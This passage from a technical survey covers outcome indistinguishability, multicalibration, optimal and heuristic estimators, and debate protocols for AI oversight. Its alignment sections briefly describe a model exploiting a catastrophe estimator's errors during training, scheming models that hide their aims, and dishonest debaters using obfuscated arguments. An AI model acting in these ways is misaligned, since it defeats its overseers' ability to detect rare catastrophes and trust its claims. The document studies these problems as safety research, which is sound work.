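Dwork and colleagues also examine a stricter game, in which the distinguisher receives the real outcome along with either the true probability or the prediction. A simple distinguisher makes this game nearly impossible for a predictor to pass. It rejects with probability equal to the gap between the outcome and the number it receives. If every outcome is determined in advance, the true probabilities equal the outcomes, so the distinguisher never rejects them. It rejects predictions with probability equal to their average distance from the outcomes, so a predictor can pass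 only by knowing nearly every outcome beforehand.

### Four levels of access

So far the distinguisher knows nothing about the predictor. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patient files with either real or simulated outcomes, and it may have one of four levels of access to the program:

1. With no access, it receives only the files and the outcomes.
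2. With sample access, it also receives the program's prediction for each patient in the sample.
3. With oracle access, it can run the program on any other patient, for example one who differs from the patient in the file only in age.
4. With code access, it can read the program itself.

Sample access already makes a difference on the odd-even stream. Suppose a predictor scrambles the date, in a way unrelated to the real bits, and uses the result to give 100% to four fifths of the odd days and 0% to the rest. On even days it gives 0% to four fifths and 100% to the rest. Its long-run record is the same as that of the defensive forecaster that repeated the previous bit of the same parity. A distinguisher that has no access to the predictions and cannot reproduce the scrambling cannot tell the simulated bits from the real ones. With sample access, it can accept whenever the bit equals the prediction,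 which is true of every simulated bit but only 68% of real ones.

This predictor is multiaccurate but not multicalibrated. More generally, Dwork and colleagues prove that, for closely related classes of groups and distinguishers, indistinguishability with no access is equivalent to multiaccuracy, and with sample access it is equivalent to multicalibration.

Multiaccuracy follows from the formula for the advantage. For a group S, take the distinguisher that accepts if the person is in S and the outcome is 1. Its weight is 1 inside S and 0 outside, so its advantage is the average error in S multiplied by the share of the population in S. If every group contains at least a fraction γ of the population and all these distinguishers have advantage at most αγ, then the average error in each group is at most α, which is multiaccuracy up to α.

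In the other direction, each distinguisher defines two groups, the people it accepts when given outcome 1 and those it accepts when given outcome 0. Its advantage is at most the sum of the average errors in the two groups, so multiaccuracy up to ε/2 keeps the advantage to at most ε. For the parity distinguisher, the two groups are the odd days and the even days. Checking whether someone is in one of these groups takes about as much computation as running the distinguisher, so efficient distinguishers correspond to efficiently recognisable groups.

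For multicalibration, the distinguishers also check whether the prediction has a particular value, and the proof rounds the predictions to a limited number of values. The translation requires a smaller ε here. Suppose there are ten possible scores, the smallest group makes up 10% of the population, and α is 0.1. Multicalibration then applies to any score that at least 1% of that group receives, and those people may be only 0.1% of the population. An error of 0.1 on so few people gives a distinguisher an advantage of only 0.0001, so ε must be that small. In the other direction, multicalibration up to ε/4 is enough to guarantee outcome indistinguishability up to ε.

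Indistinguishability under oracle access is stronger than multicalibration only if the board chooses its queries after seeing the case. Suppose instead that the board studies the program beforehand for as long as it likes and keeps notes of a fixed length. For every possible set of notes, there is a sample-access distinguisher with those notes built in. If none of these distinguishers can tell the predictor's outcomes from real ones, neither can the board.

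### The cost of the stronger levels

For the first two levels, if each distinguisher is a circuit with s logic gates, a predictor with about s/ε² gates is enough, however complicated the truth is. The audit-and-correct method builds this predictor in at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 33 for ε = 0.1.

The same method works with oracle access, but each corrected predictor has to run the distinguisher that found the last error. If that distinguisher makes q queries, the new predictor contains q copies of the old one, and the bound on its size becomes s·q^O(1/ε²). With ten queries and 33 corrections, the bound exceeds 10³⁰ gates. With code access, a distinguisher needs time to read the predictor, so the definition lets distinguishers grow with the predictor. If a distinguisher's size may be the kth power of the predictor's, each correction can raise the predictor's size to roughly the kth power,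 and the bound is doubly exponential in 1/ε², although neither this bound nor the one for oracle access depends on how complicated the truth is.

Some of this computation is probably unavoidable. The argument assumes that a class of problems called BPP is smaller than one called PSPACE, which nearly all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory (polynomial in the size of the input), even if it needs an enormous amount of time. One example is deciding who wins a game of Hex on a large board if both sides play perfectly. BPP contains the problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of time if it may toss coins and occasionally make a mistake.

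If they are right, there is a population with outcomes for which no fast predictor can pass the tests of even a modest number of fast distinguishers that have oracle access to it. This is surprising because a fast distinguisher should be unable to check the answer to a problem it cannot solve. In the proof, the distinguisher checks the answer by querying the predictor.

Dwork and colleagues also prove a version about counting, which makes the method easier to follow. Each case is a question about a network of acquaintances. The easiest questions are about the number of triangles, which are sets of three people who all know each other. The next easiest are about such sets of four, then five, and so on.

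1. The first distinguisher counts the triangles itself and accepts only correct outcomes. Real outcomes are always correct, so the predictor has to get nearly all questions about triangles right.
2. The second distinguisher checks questions about sets of four. For each person, it asks the predictor how many triangles there are among that person's acquaintances. It adds up the answers and divides by four, because it has counted each set once for every member.
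3. The predictor therefore has to get questions about sets of four right too. The third distinguisher uses those answers to check sets of five, and the chain continues.

Every distinguisher in the chain is fast, but the last one forces the predictor to solve the hardest problem. Because the outcomes are single bits, the proof uses a bit that is as hard to compute as the count. It also relies on a method for recovering a correct answer from a predictor that is wrong on a few questions. For networks of d people, the distinguishers need time of about d³. Counting sets of k people is widely believed to take time that grows like d to a power proportional to k, and if it does, the predictor's running time must grow that way too.

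The PSPACE version replaces counting with a chain of problems that ends in one as hard as anything in PSPACE. It needs a weaker assumption, but it only rules out predictors that keep the advantage extremely small, and generating its cases takes exponential time.

Courts in the United States often use programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Dwork and colleagues argue that the result supports the demand that auditors be able to query such programs, not just see past predictions. The theorem shows that queries can make an auditor far more powerful, but it uses a population constructed for the purpose, in which some cases contain the answers to others. Nobody knows whether criminal records contain anything similar.

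Even a predictor that passes the tests of distinguishers with access to its code can be far from the truth, and the distinguishers may lack the information needed to detect the error. If a hospital later adds genetic data to its files, the old predictor may fail. The developers can then resume correcting it. New information can require only a limited number of large corrections, because each reduces the same squared distance from the truth.

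### Outcomes with more than two values

A single probability, such as 30%, is a complete prediction for a yes-or-no outcome, but many outcomes are quantities, such as the number of days a patient spends in hospital. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines several versions of outcome indistinguishability for quantities. In the strictest version, the predictor gives a complete probability distribution for each person, and the distinguisher may inspect it. The paper also gives a learning algorithm for outcomes with a large but finite number of possible values.

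Complete distributions can be unwieldy, so a developer may predict only a mean and a variance and assume a bell curve. This can fail however well she chooses them. For example, hospital stays are counted in whole days, but a draw from a bell curve is almost never a whole number, so a distinguisher that accepts only whole numbers has an advantage of nearly 1.

A predictor can also give the mean and variance without specifying a distribution. One version of the definition then requires a single model with these means and variances whose outcomes none of the distinguishers can tell from real ones. A weaker version allows a different model for each distinguisher and admits only distinguishers whose chance of accepting depends on the outcome's distribution only through its mean and variance.

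The weaker version is again equivalent to a form of multicalibration, but one that compares only people with the same predicted mean. A group's mean is the average of its members' means, but its variance is generally not the average of their variances. If half of a group always has the outcome 0 and the other half always has 1, every member has variance 0 but the group has variance 0.25. An auditor who compared the predicted variances with the variance of the whole group's outcomes would therefore find an error in a perfect predictor. Earlier work on multicalibrated variances had already restricted the comparison to people with the same predicted mean. *Beyond Bernoulli* shows that this restriction is necessary, since without it even the stricter version does not guarantee that predicted variances are close to the true ones.

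### How many examples a learner needs

The 2021 paper showed that a learner needs at most about log(|D|/(εδ))/ε⁴ examples to make predictions that a class D of |D| distinguishers can't tell from the truth, with failure probability at most δ. For a million distinguishers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 190,000 examples, ignoring a constant factor. The formula is useless for infinite classes, and it overstates the number of examples needed if many distinguishers are nearly alike.

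In *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022), Hu, Peale and Reingold replace the logarithm of |D| with the fat-shattering dimension of the class, which is the largest number of cases on which the distinguishers can produce every combination of clearly high and clearly low values. It extends the VC dimension from groups to functions with intermediate values. They also prove a matching lower bound for learners who know nothing about the truth or how the cases are distributed.

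If the learner knows something about the truth, we have to consider the predictors and distinguishers together. Suppose she knows that the outcome never occurs in one half of the population and knows nothing about the other half. She can trivially withstand distinguishers that examine only the first half, but withstanding an equally complex class that examines only the second half may require her to learn almost everything about that half.

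Hu and colleagues characterize how many examples a learner needs when she knows the distribution of cases and a class of predictors that contains the truth. The answer depends on how many predictors it takes to approximate the whole class, treating two as close if no distinguisher separates them well. Reversing the roles and counting distinguishers leads to essentially the same number of examples, which connects the problem to an old conjecture in geometry. If the truth may lie outside the class and the learner only has to do nearly as well as its best member, she may need far more examples. Ordinary classification has no such gap, because the same measure of complexity determines how many examples are needed in both cases.

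Hu and colleagues argue that outcome indistinguishability is useful even where fairness does not matter. For example, a self-driving car with a 1% error rate might make all its errors on parked vehicles, or all of them on harmless leaves. When there is too little data to avoid every error, a developer can choose distinguishers that focus on large obstacles.

### Forecasting one case at a time

Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024), in *From Fairness to Infinity*, carry the idea over to the online setting. Each distinguisher is now a function f of the context and the forecast, and the forecaster has to ensure that

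|Σ E[(yₜ − pₜ) f(xₜ, pₜ)]|, summed over T days,

grows more slowly than T. Defensive forecasting already does this for continuous functions, and the new algorithm builds on K29*, Vovk's refinement of K29. On each day the forecaster looks for a zero of

Sₜ(p) = Σ K((xₜ, p), (xᵢ, pᵢ))(yᵢ − pᵢ) + ½K((xₜ, p), (xₜ, p))(1 − 2p).

The sum over past days is the same as in K29. The extra term accounts for today's error, using the identity (y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(y − p). With this term, the squared length of the accumulated error grows by at most p(1 − p)K a day instead of K. On the odd-even stream, forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 give p(1 − p) = 0.16. If the kernel never exceeds 1, then for a distinguisher of norm 1 (the norm measures how complex the function is for the given kernel), the bound after a million days is √(1 + 160,000), or about 400, which averages 0.0004 a day.

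The algorithm also handles distinguishers that are discontinuous in the forecast, such as one that checks only forecasts between 0.3 and 0.4. Where Sₜ jumps past zero, the forecaster chooses randomly between two nearby forecasts, as in Vovk's method, and the distance between them shrinks roughly as 1/t³. The total error of each distinguisher grows at most as √T. This is consistent with the lower bounds for online multicalibration, because multicalibration error adds up the violations at all forecast values.

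Dwork and colleagues use the algorithm to predict which members of a professional network will connect. Their distinguishers can check pairs of demographic groups, the number of shared contacts or the pattern of links around the two people. But the bound may worsen by a factor of m if the kernel has to cover m arbitrary groups.

### Predictors that withstand larger distinguishers

At the first two levels of access, the predictor is larger than the distinguishers it withstands. It has about s/ε² gates, while they have s. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan gave examples in 2009 that made this look unavoidable. One example fixes the predictor's size, then uses a slightly more complex function, picked at random from a suitable family, to determine the outcomes. No predictor of the fixed size is likely to correlate noticeably with this function, but a distinguisher slightly larger than the predictor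 can compute the function and check every outcome.

Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, observe that the example depends on the order of the choices. If the truth is fixed first and the predictor's size may depend on it, there are predictors, called supersimulators, that withstand distinguishers much larger than themselves. For every yes-or-no function of n bits, every k and every ε, there is a size s between n and n^(k^O(1/ε²)) and a predictor of size at most s against which no distinguisher of size up to s^k has an advantage greater than ε.

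One proof uses the audit-and-correct method again, but each audit covers all distinguishers of size up to the kth power of the predictor's current size. The predictor grows with every correction, but the number of corrections has the same kind of limit as before, which doesn't depend on the truth. So the audit eventually finds nothing to correct, at a predictor size that does depend on the truth. This is essentially the 2021 construction for code access, where distinguishers also grow with the predictor, and Dwork and Tankala say the result was already implicit there.

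Their example has k = 100 and ε = 0.1, which gives an upper limit on s of about n^(10³⁰⁰). This is polynomial in n, but for inputs of fewer than 10³⁰⁰ bits, it also allows a circuit that stores every answer. At these values, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing new for any realistic input, though a particular truth may have a far smaller supersimulator.

The result is more useful as a tool for other proofs. In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025, revised April 2026), Dwork and Tankala ask which properties of an unknown function a small circuit can test from a few random examples. They show that these are essentially the properties that depend only on the function's averages over a limited number of sets, where a small circuit can tell which set an input belongs to. The proof replaces the function with a simple predictor and then replaces the testing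 circuit with a simpler one. The second step uses the predictor as a distinguisher. Because the predictor is slightly larger than the testing circuit, the simpler circuit must be indistinguishable from the original even to a distinguisher larger than itself.

Dwork and Tankala compare their argument with a 2024 result on neural networks. A network that minimises squared error among all networks of its size is automatically multicalibrated, except at a limited number of sizes. At each of these sizes, a somewhat larger network could correct the miscalibration and noticeably reduce the error. There are only so many such sizes because the error can fall noticeably only a limited number of times.

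## Estimators from alignment research whose errors cannot be predicted

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have also defined a good estimate as one whose errors have no pattern that could be used to improve it. They apply this idea to mathematical quantities that have an exact value but may take too much computation to find.

### The best estimate an efficient program can make

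Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a bet. A car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate, and a friend who is no better at mental arithmetic than you are offers you ten to one that the number is not prime. You cannot factor it in your head, but about one number in 16 of this size is prime, and you can see that this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The probability that it is prime is therefore a little over 20%, and you should take the bet. (You would lose, because 7614829 is 271 × 28099.)

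This 20% cannot be checked against a frequency, because it concerns a single number. Kosoy therefore judges an estimator on questions drawn from a probability distribution, as in average-case complexity theory, which concerns how hard problems are on typical inputs. A problem consists of a function f, which gives the correct answer f(x) to each question x, and a distribution over questions for every size k. For yes-or-no questions, f(x) is 1 or 0.

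An estimator P is a program that receives x and k and runs in time polynomial in k. It is optimal if, for every other such program Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k and ε(k) is an error term that becomes small for large k. In the strictest version, ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/kᵈ for every d.

Computers can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time, so the optimal estimate for a long number plate is the correct answer. Other questions stay uncertain. Let g be a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers believe such functions exist. Someone picks two random strings of bits, s and y, and reveals y and g(s). The question is whether the number of positions where s and y both have a 1 is odd. Together, y and g(s) determine the answer, because g is one-to-one. But no efficient program can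 guess it noticeably better than a coin toss, so the constant estimate ½ is optimal.

### From smallest error to unpredictable error

Kosoy also gives a second condition, which is about tests instead of rivals. For every bounded function S that a polynomial-time program can compute,

|E[(P(x) − f(x)) · S(x, P(x))]| ≤ ε(k).

The test S can use both the question and the estimate, so it is the same kind of weighting as in multicalibration. The class contains every efficient weighting, and none of them is allowed to correlate noticeably with the error.

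The two conditions are nearly equivalent. Suppose some test S with values between −1 and 1 has an average product c with the error P − f. Subtracting cS from P then lowers the mean squared error by at least c², as a correction does in multicalibration. If P is optimal, c² is at most ε, so c is at most √ε. An allowance of 0.0001 in squared error thus permits a correlation of 0.01. (The corrected program has to know the right c for each size. The theorem therefore lets programs use a few bits of "advice", a string that may depend on k but not on the question, and that the program gets for free.)

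In the other direction, the squared error of any rival Q is

E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] + E[(Q − P)²] + 2E[(P − f)(Q − P)].

The last term tests P's error with the weight Q − P, so it is close to zero if P passes all tests. The middle term is never negative, so Q cannot do noticeably better than P. If Q is optimal too, the middle term must be small, and two optimal estimators for the same problem therefore agree on almost all questions.

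Optimal estimators obey several laws of probability in approximate form, including one for conditional probability. Let a(x) be 1 if x has property A, and b(x) be 1 if it has property B. Suppose P estimates b optimally over all questions, and R estimates a optimally over only those questions that have B. The product PR is then an optimal estimate for "A and B", just as the probability of both is the probability of B times that of A given B. The proof splits the error in two:

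PR − ba = (P − b)R + b(R − a).

We multiply both sides by any test S and take the average. The first term on the right is P's error with the efficient weight RS, so it is close to zero. The second term is R's error on questions with B, where R passes every test.

Conversely, dividing an optimal estimate for "A and B" by one for B gives an optimal estimate for A given B, provided B is not too rare. If it is hard to recognise that a question lacks B, the conditional estimate is essentially unique even for questions that lack it. One can then ask how likely A would be if a question that lacks B had it. Classical logic gives no useful answer, because a false assumption about a mathematical fact implies every statement.

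### When an optimal estimator exists

To prove that optimal estimators exist, Kosoy gives running time its own parameter t, separate from the size of the question, and allows the error term to be large at some values of t, as long as it is small on average when t is measured on a double-logarithmic scale. Polynomially more time can always improve an estimate, but only a limited number of the improvements can be large, as in the proof for supersimulators, and the rest are small enough to ignore.

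With this error term, every problem has an optimal estimator if programs may use advice of logarithmic length. For each size and running time, the advice specifies the short program with the smallest squared error. The theorem does not show how to find this program, and the advice may be uncomputable.

Kosoy's second existence theorem is more useful. It covers problems for which an efficient program can generate random questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers. The example with g is such a problem, because anyone who picks s and y first can compute both g(s) and the answer. The estimator generates many solved examples, tries all programs up to a logarithmic length on them, and picks the one with the smallest squared error. It then runs this program on the real question. There are only polynomially many such programs, and the estimator needs no advice unless the generator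 does.

Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose every question of size k has the same answer, the kth bit of a sequence that no efficient program can compute. Always estimating ½ is not optimal here, because for every k, either the program that always outputs 0 or the one that always outputs 1 is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do nearly as well as both, so its error must go to zero, which is impossible if the bits are too hard to compute.

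### Forecasting with incomplete models

An optimal estimator needs a fixed source of questions. A forecaster of a sequence may know only one regularity in a process that is otherwise too complicated to describe. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) considers a stream of bits that come in pairs, where the second bit of each pair copies the first and the first bits may follow any rule. If a Bayesian's hypotheses each describe the entire stream, they may all be wrong, so the usual theorems do not guarantee that the Bayesian will learn the copying rule.

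Kosoy describes such partial knowledge with an incomplete model, a convex set M of probability distributions over infinite sequences. Convex means that M contains all mixtures of its members. The model for the paired bits contains every distribution under which the second bit in each pair always equals the first.

The main theorem starts from any list of incomplete models, which may be infinite. It states that a single forecaster exists for the whole list. If the true distribution belongs to a model M on the list, then with probability 1

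distance(Fₙ, Mₙ) → 0.

Here Fₙ is the forecast for the entire future after n observations, and Mₙ is, roughly, the model M updated on those observations. The user can choose how much weight the distance gives to the remote future, which determines how far ahead the forecasts have to be reliable. On the paired bits, the probability that the copying will hold ten pairs from now goes to 1, even if an adversary picks the first bit of each pair after seeing the forecasts.

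An incomplete model of the odd-even stream could set the probability that the bit is 1 to 0.8 on odd days and leave it unspecified on even days. The forecasts for odd days would then approach 0.8 even if an adversary chose the bits on even days.

The proof generalises the market of logical induction from sentences to sequences. A gambler chooses a function β(F, x) that varies continuously with the forecast F and the actual sequence x, and receives

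β(F, x) − E[β(F, x′)], where x′ is a random sequence drawn from F.

The second term is the price, which makes the bet fair if the forecast is right. As in logical induction, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is a forecast at which the gamblers as a group cannot make a net profit, so no single gambler with a finite budget can make unlimited profit.

Each model has its own gamblers. Suppose a sensor shows 0, 1 or 2, and 30% of the time its reading is chosen uniformly at random. The corresponding model contains every distribution that gives each reading a probability of at least 10%. If the forecaster gives the reading 2 a probability of only 4%, a gambler can pay 0.04 for a share that pays 1 if the reading is 2, and the share's expected value is at least 0.10 under every distribution in the model. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, whenever a forecast lies outside a closed convex set of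 distributions, there is a bet whose expected value is higher under every distribution in the set than under the forecast. If the forecasts stayed at least some fixed distance from a true model, its gamblers would make unlimited profits.

The tests in this theory are therefore the bets of any countable collection of gamblers. Kosoy does not limit the gamblers' computing power or analyse how long the forecaster takes to run, so the theorem is not yet a practical method.

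### Estimates that follow from arguments

Logical inductors and Kosoy's estimator for generated examples rely on methods that have done well so far, but mathematicians often make good estimates without such a record. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) tries to capture this kind of reasoning. The paper came from the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to explain and control the behaviour of neural networks. It introduces the heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). The estimator treats two parts of an expression as independent unless an argument shows a connection. It therefore multiplies estimates by default, whereas Kosoy proved that estimates multiply in one situation where two events look independent to efficient programs.

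A follow-up paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), gives an example about prime numbers. Let N be a billion. About one in N whole numbers near e^N is prime, so there should be about 1,000 primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N. We can be confident that the count is between 500 and 2,000, although proving this might take a hopelessly long calculation.

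Like a proof checker, the estimator does not look for arguments itself, so its estimates are only as good as the arguments it is given. It should give the correct value for a constant, and its estimates should be linear, so that G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π). If an argument proves that Y is at least 0, the estimate of Y should also be at least 0. The 2022 paper left open whether any algorithm can accept all intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

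For a small estimate, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and its expected value is 4.5. Each argument proves the value of one digit:

| Digits proved so far | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---|
| None | 20 × 4.5 = 90 |
| √101 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90 |
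| All twenty | 78 |

### Errors that the estimator cannot predict itself

Christiano and colleagues propose that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their first condition, iterated estimation, requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is part of Π.

An estimator given only the arguments in Π′ should have a current estimate equal to the expected value of its estimate after it receives the rest. Before it receives the digit of √101, its estimate is 90. Afterwards, its estimate will be 85.5 plus that digit, which averages 90 over the ten possible digits. The prices of a logical inductor approximately satisfy a similar law.

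This condition tests only the average error. The second condition, error orthogonality, also allows other estimates as weightings:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0 whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π.

The test is the estimator's own estimate of any quantity X, based on arguments it has already used for Y. The estimator also evaluates its error against this test, because the outer G estimates the product of the two.

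Let X be the digit of √101, and suppose the estimator has used the proof of this digit when estimating Y. Its remaining error comes from the other 19 digits, which X does not help predict. If it has not used the proof, its estimate is 90, and a test that uses X can predict part of the error. The average of (X − 4.5)X over the ten possible digits is 8.25, so the average product of the error and X is no longer zero. This does not violate the condition, which only admits tests based on arguments in Π, but it shows that errors can become predictable when an estimator ignores an argument it has been given.

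A program could satisfy iterated estimation by detecting when Y contains a call to G itself and returning the required value. Nobody knows whether the other conditions rule out such tricks. The two conditions also do little to help find a good estimator, because even their simplest consequences are about expressions that contain the code of G.

### Accuracy over many expressions

Christiano and colleagues therefore replace the outer G with a real average. They draw Y from a known distribution of expressions and call an estimator f accurate with respect to a predictor X if

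E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0.

Here the designer chooses the predictors that serve as tests, usually quantities that are easy to compute from the expression. With X = 1, the condition means that the average error is zero. With X = f(Y), it means that the error does not correlate with the estimate, which the paper calls self-accuracy. An estimator that meets the condition for every predictor in a set is multiaccurate, a term that Christiano and colleagues borrow from fairness research.

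Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator f = 3c₂ has an average error of zero and is self-accurate. But its error is 2c₁, and the product of this error with c₁ averages 2, so f is not accurate with respect to c₁. Adding 2c₁ to f makes it accurate with respect to c₁ and, in this example, exactly equal to Y.

In general, f is accurate with respect to X exactly when adding a multiple of X to f cannot reduce f's mean squared error. Linear regression therefore gives a simple way to merge several estimates. The linear combination with the smallest mean squared error is accurate with respect to each of them and also self-accurate, but it is difficult to compute.

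### Two barriers

The first test case is estimating the average product of n jointly normal random variables with mean zero. It matters because the same problem arises in estimating the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but estimating the average of a product requires knowing how the factors depend on each other.

For four variables, the average product is

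C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃,

where C₁₂ is the covariance of the first two variables. There is one term for every way of dividing the variables into pairs. With 20 variables there are already more than 650 million terms, so an argument may cover only some of them.

Let u, v and w be the three terms for four variables. If one argument yields the estimate u + v and another yields v + w, adding the two counts v twice. If the covariances are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, regression multiplies each estimate by ⅔ before adding them. The error is (u − v + w)/3, which is uncorrelated with both estimates.

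The factor ⅔ depends on how many terms the two sums share. A program can quickly compute each of two large sums with compact descriptions, but Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the terms they share is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. In the proof, the terms of one sum represent all the ways to make the variables of a logical formula true or false, and the terms of the other represent all the ways to satisfy each clause. The shared terms are the assignments that make the whole formula true.

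This rules out an efficient exact merge by linear regression. A more complicated merge might still work, though Christiano and colleagues conjecture that none does. Kosoy's existence theorems do not settle the conjecture, because they allow small errors and require answers within a fixed range.

An approximate version requires only that

(E[(Y − f)X])² ≤ ε² E[X²] E[f²].

A program can achieve this by drawing random terms from one sum and checking how many of them belong to the other. This is efficient unless the estimates are nearly redundant. If two enormous sums differ in a single term, the running time becomes exponential. It is an open question whether another algorithm can avoid this.

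The second test case shows that an accurate estimate can be absurd even when it is easy to compute. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products, each with one entry from every row and column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Presuming that the choices in different rows are independent gives the estimate ½(a + b)(c + d). Presuming the same for columns gives ½(a + c)(b + d). A third estimate, (a + b + c + d)²/8, uses only the total of all entries.

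Christiano and colleagues merge the three by regression over matrices with independent, normally distributed entries. For 2 × 2 matrices, their formula reduces to

row estimate + column estimate − total estimate + ½.

If a = 3 and the other three entries are 0.1, the permanent is 0.31, and the row and column estimates both equal it. The merged estimate is 0.31 + 0.31 − 1.36 + 0.5, which is about −0.24. A sum of products of positive numbers cannot be negative, yet the merged estimator passes every accuracy test on the list, because the tests only concern averages over all matrices, including those with negative entries.

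Another natural estimator combines the three by multiplication and avoids negative values, but it is not accurate. Christiano and colleagues conclude from the two cases that requiring accuracy is unlikely to be the right way to make errors unpredictable. They still want an estimator that cannot predict its own errors, but they leave open how to define one. The hardness result alone might not justify giving up accuracy, since approximate merging often works. The negative permanent is the better reason to give it up, because more computing power would not fix it.

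### Competing with sampling

*Competing with sampling* describes a more concrete goal that the Alignment Research Center adopted in 2025, which is to predict the outputs of neural networks better than random sampling can. Sampling means running the network on N random inputs and averaging the results, which gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. A talk called *Low probability estimation* explains the matching sampling principle as the conjecture that a "mechanistic algorithm" can estimate any quantity at least as well as sampling can. Such an algorithm works from the structure of the network instead of generalising from sampled outputs. Like Kosoy's first condition, the principle compares an estimator with rivals, but here sampling is the only rival.

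This could matter for safety when catastrophes are rare. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, testing it on a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of finding a case. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until this estimate is acceptably small. During training, the model could also lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors, so the plan calls for an estimator that withstands such exploitation.

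The clearest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every layer feeds into the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that estimates the expected loss of wide networks with random weights without using samples. Both theory and experiments show that it is substantially more efficient than sampling. This supports the principle in one case, but the networks are untrained, and their random weights suit a presumption of independence. Training creates the dependencies that an argument would have to account for.

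A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further problem of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. An explanation of a network has limited space and must leave out most details that do not affect performance. Scheming may not affect performance either, so the method needs a reason to include it but not the other details. A researcher who had returned to the centre replied in 2026 that the centre had much clearer answers to most of these questions than a year earlier, but that the commenter might not find them more comforting.

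## Debate and agreement protocols built on calibrated prediction

In the theories covered so far, one forecaster faces tests that a judge chooses. Debate and agreement protocols have two parties who exchange claims or probabilities, and what one party says becomes a test for the other. The parties are opponents in a debate, but both want an accurate forecast in an agreement protocol.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

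Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One system gives an answer and breaks its argument into simpler claims. A second system disputes one of these claims, the first breaks that claim down further, and the process repeats until a person can judge the disputed claim. A dispute about a large change to a program might end with a person checking which version of a library the program uses. The person's verdict determines which system gets the reward.

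In 2020 Beth Barnes described a weakness of debate called the obfuscated arguments problem, which came up in her experiments with human debaters. Suppose x is the product of two large primes and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. A fast test shows that x is not prime, so both debaters know that some interval does contain one. But the honest debater has to identify that interval, which would require factoring x, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

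*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by giving up the recursion. The debater must write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check, which may take far more work than writing only the few steps a recursive debate examines.

### Probabilities instead of objections

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but no longer ask the second debater to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, breaks claims down and chooses which subclaim to examine. The second, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. The corrected version of July 2026 works as follows:

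1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with this probability produces a provisional answer. The prover earns a small reward if it matches its own.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim down into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
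4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim provisionally true or false, which settles the claim above them. Count that claim as 1 if true and 0 if false, and subtract the estimator's earlier probability for it. The prover earns the difference if it said "too low", loses it if it said "too high" and gets nothing if it said "about right".
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
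6. At the last level a person judges the claim, and the payment follows the rule in step 4 with the person's verdict in place of the draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor ρ from each level to the next, so the person's verdict counts most. Apart from the stakes, the prover's gain is the same as the sceptic's in the betting game, s(y − p), with s limited to 1, 0 and −1.

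### An example with two subclaims

Suppose the question is whether a program works, which requires both halves to work. There is one level of subclaims, and a person can check one half at the end. The stakes are ¼ for the initial answer, ½ for the consistency check in step 4, and 1 for the person's verdict.

First, suppose a failed test shows both systems that one half of the program has a bug, but neither can tell which half. The prover claims that the program works. The estimator gives this claim a probability of 0, then gives 50% to "only the first half works" and 50% to "only the second half works". Every draw contains a broken half, so the estimator is consistent. The prover must pick a half and say whether 50% is too high or too low, and on average it gains nothing by guessing. It could have gained 0.25 from this estimator by saying that the program is broken.

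Now suppose the program works and the prover says so. An honest estimator gives a probability of 100% throughout. A lying estimator could give the same numbers as before, 0% and then 50% for each half, but the prover would then say that 50% is too low, and the person would find that the half works.

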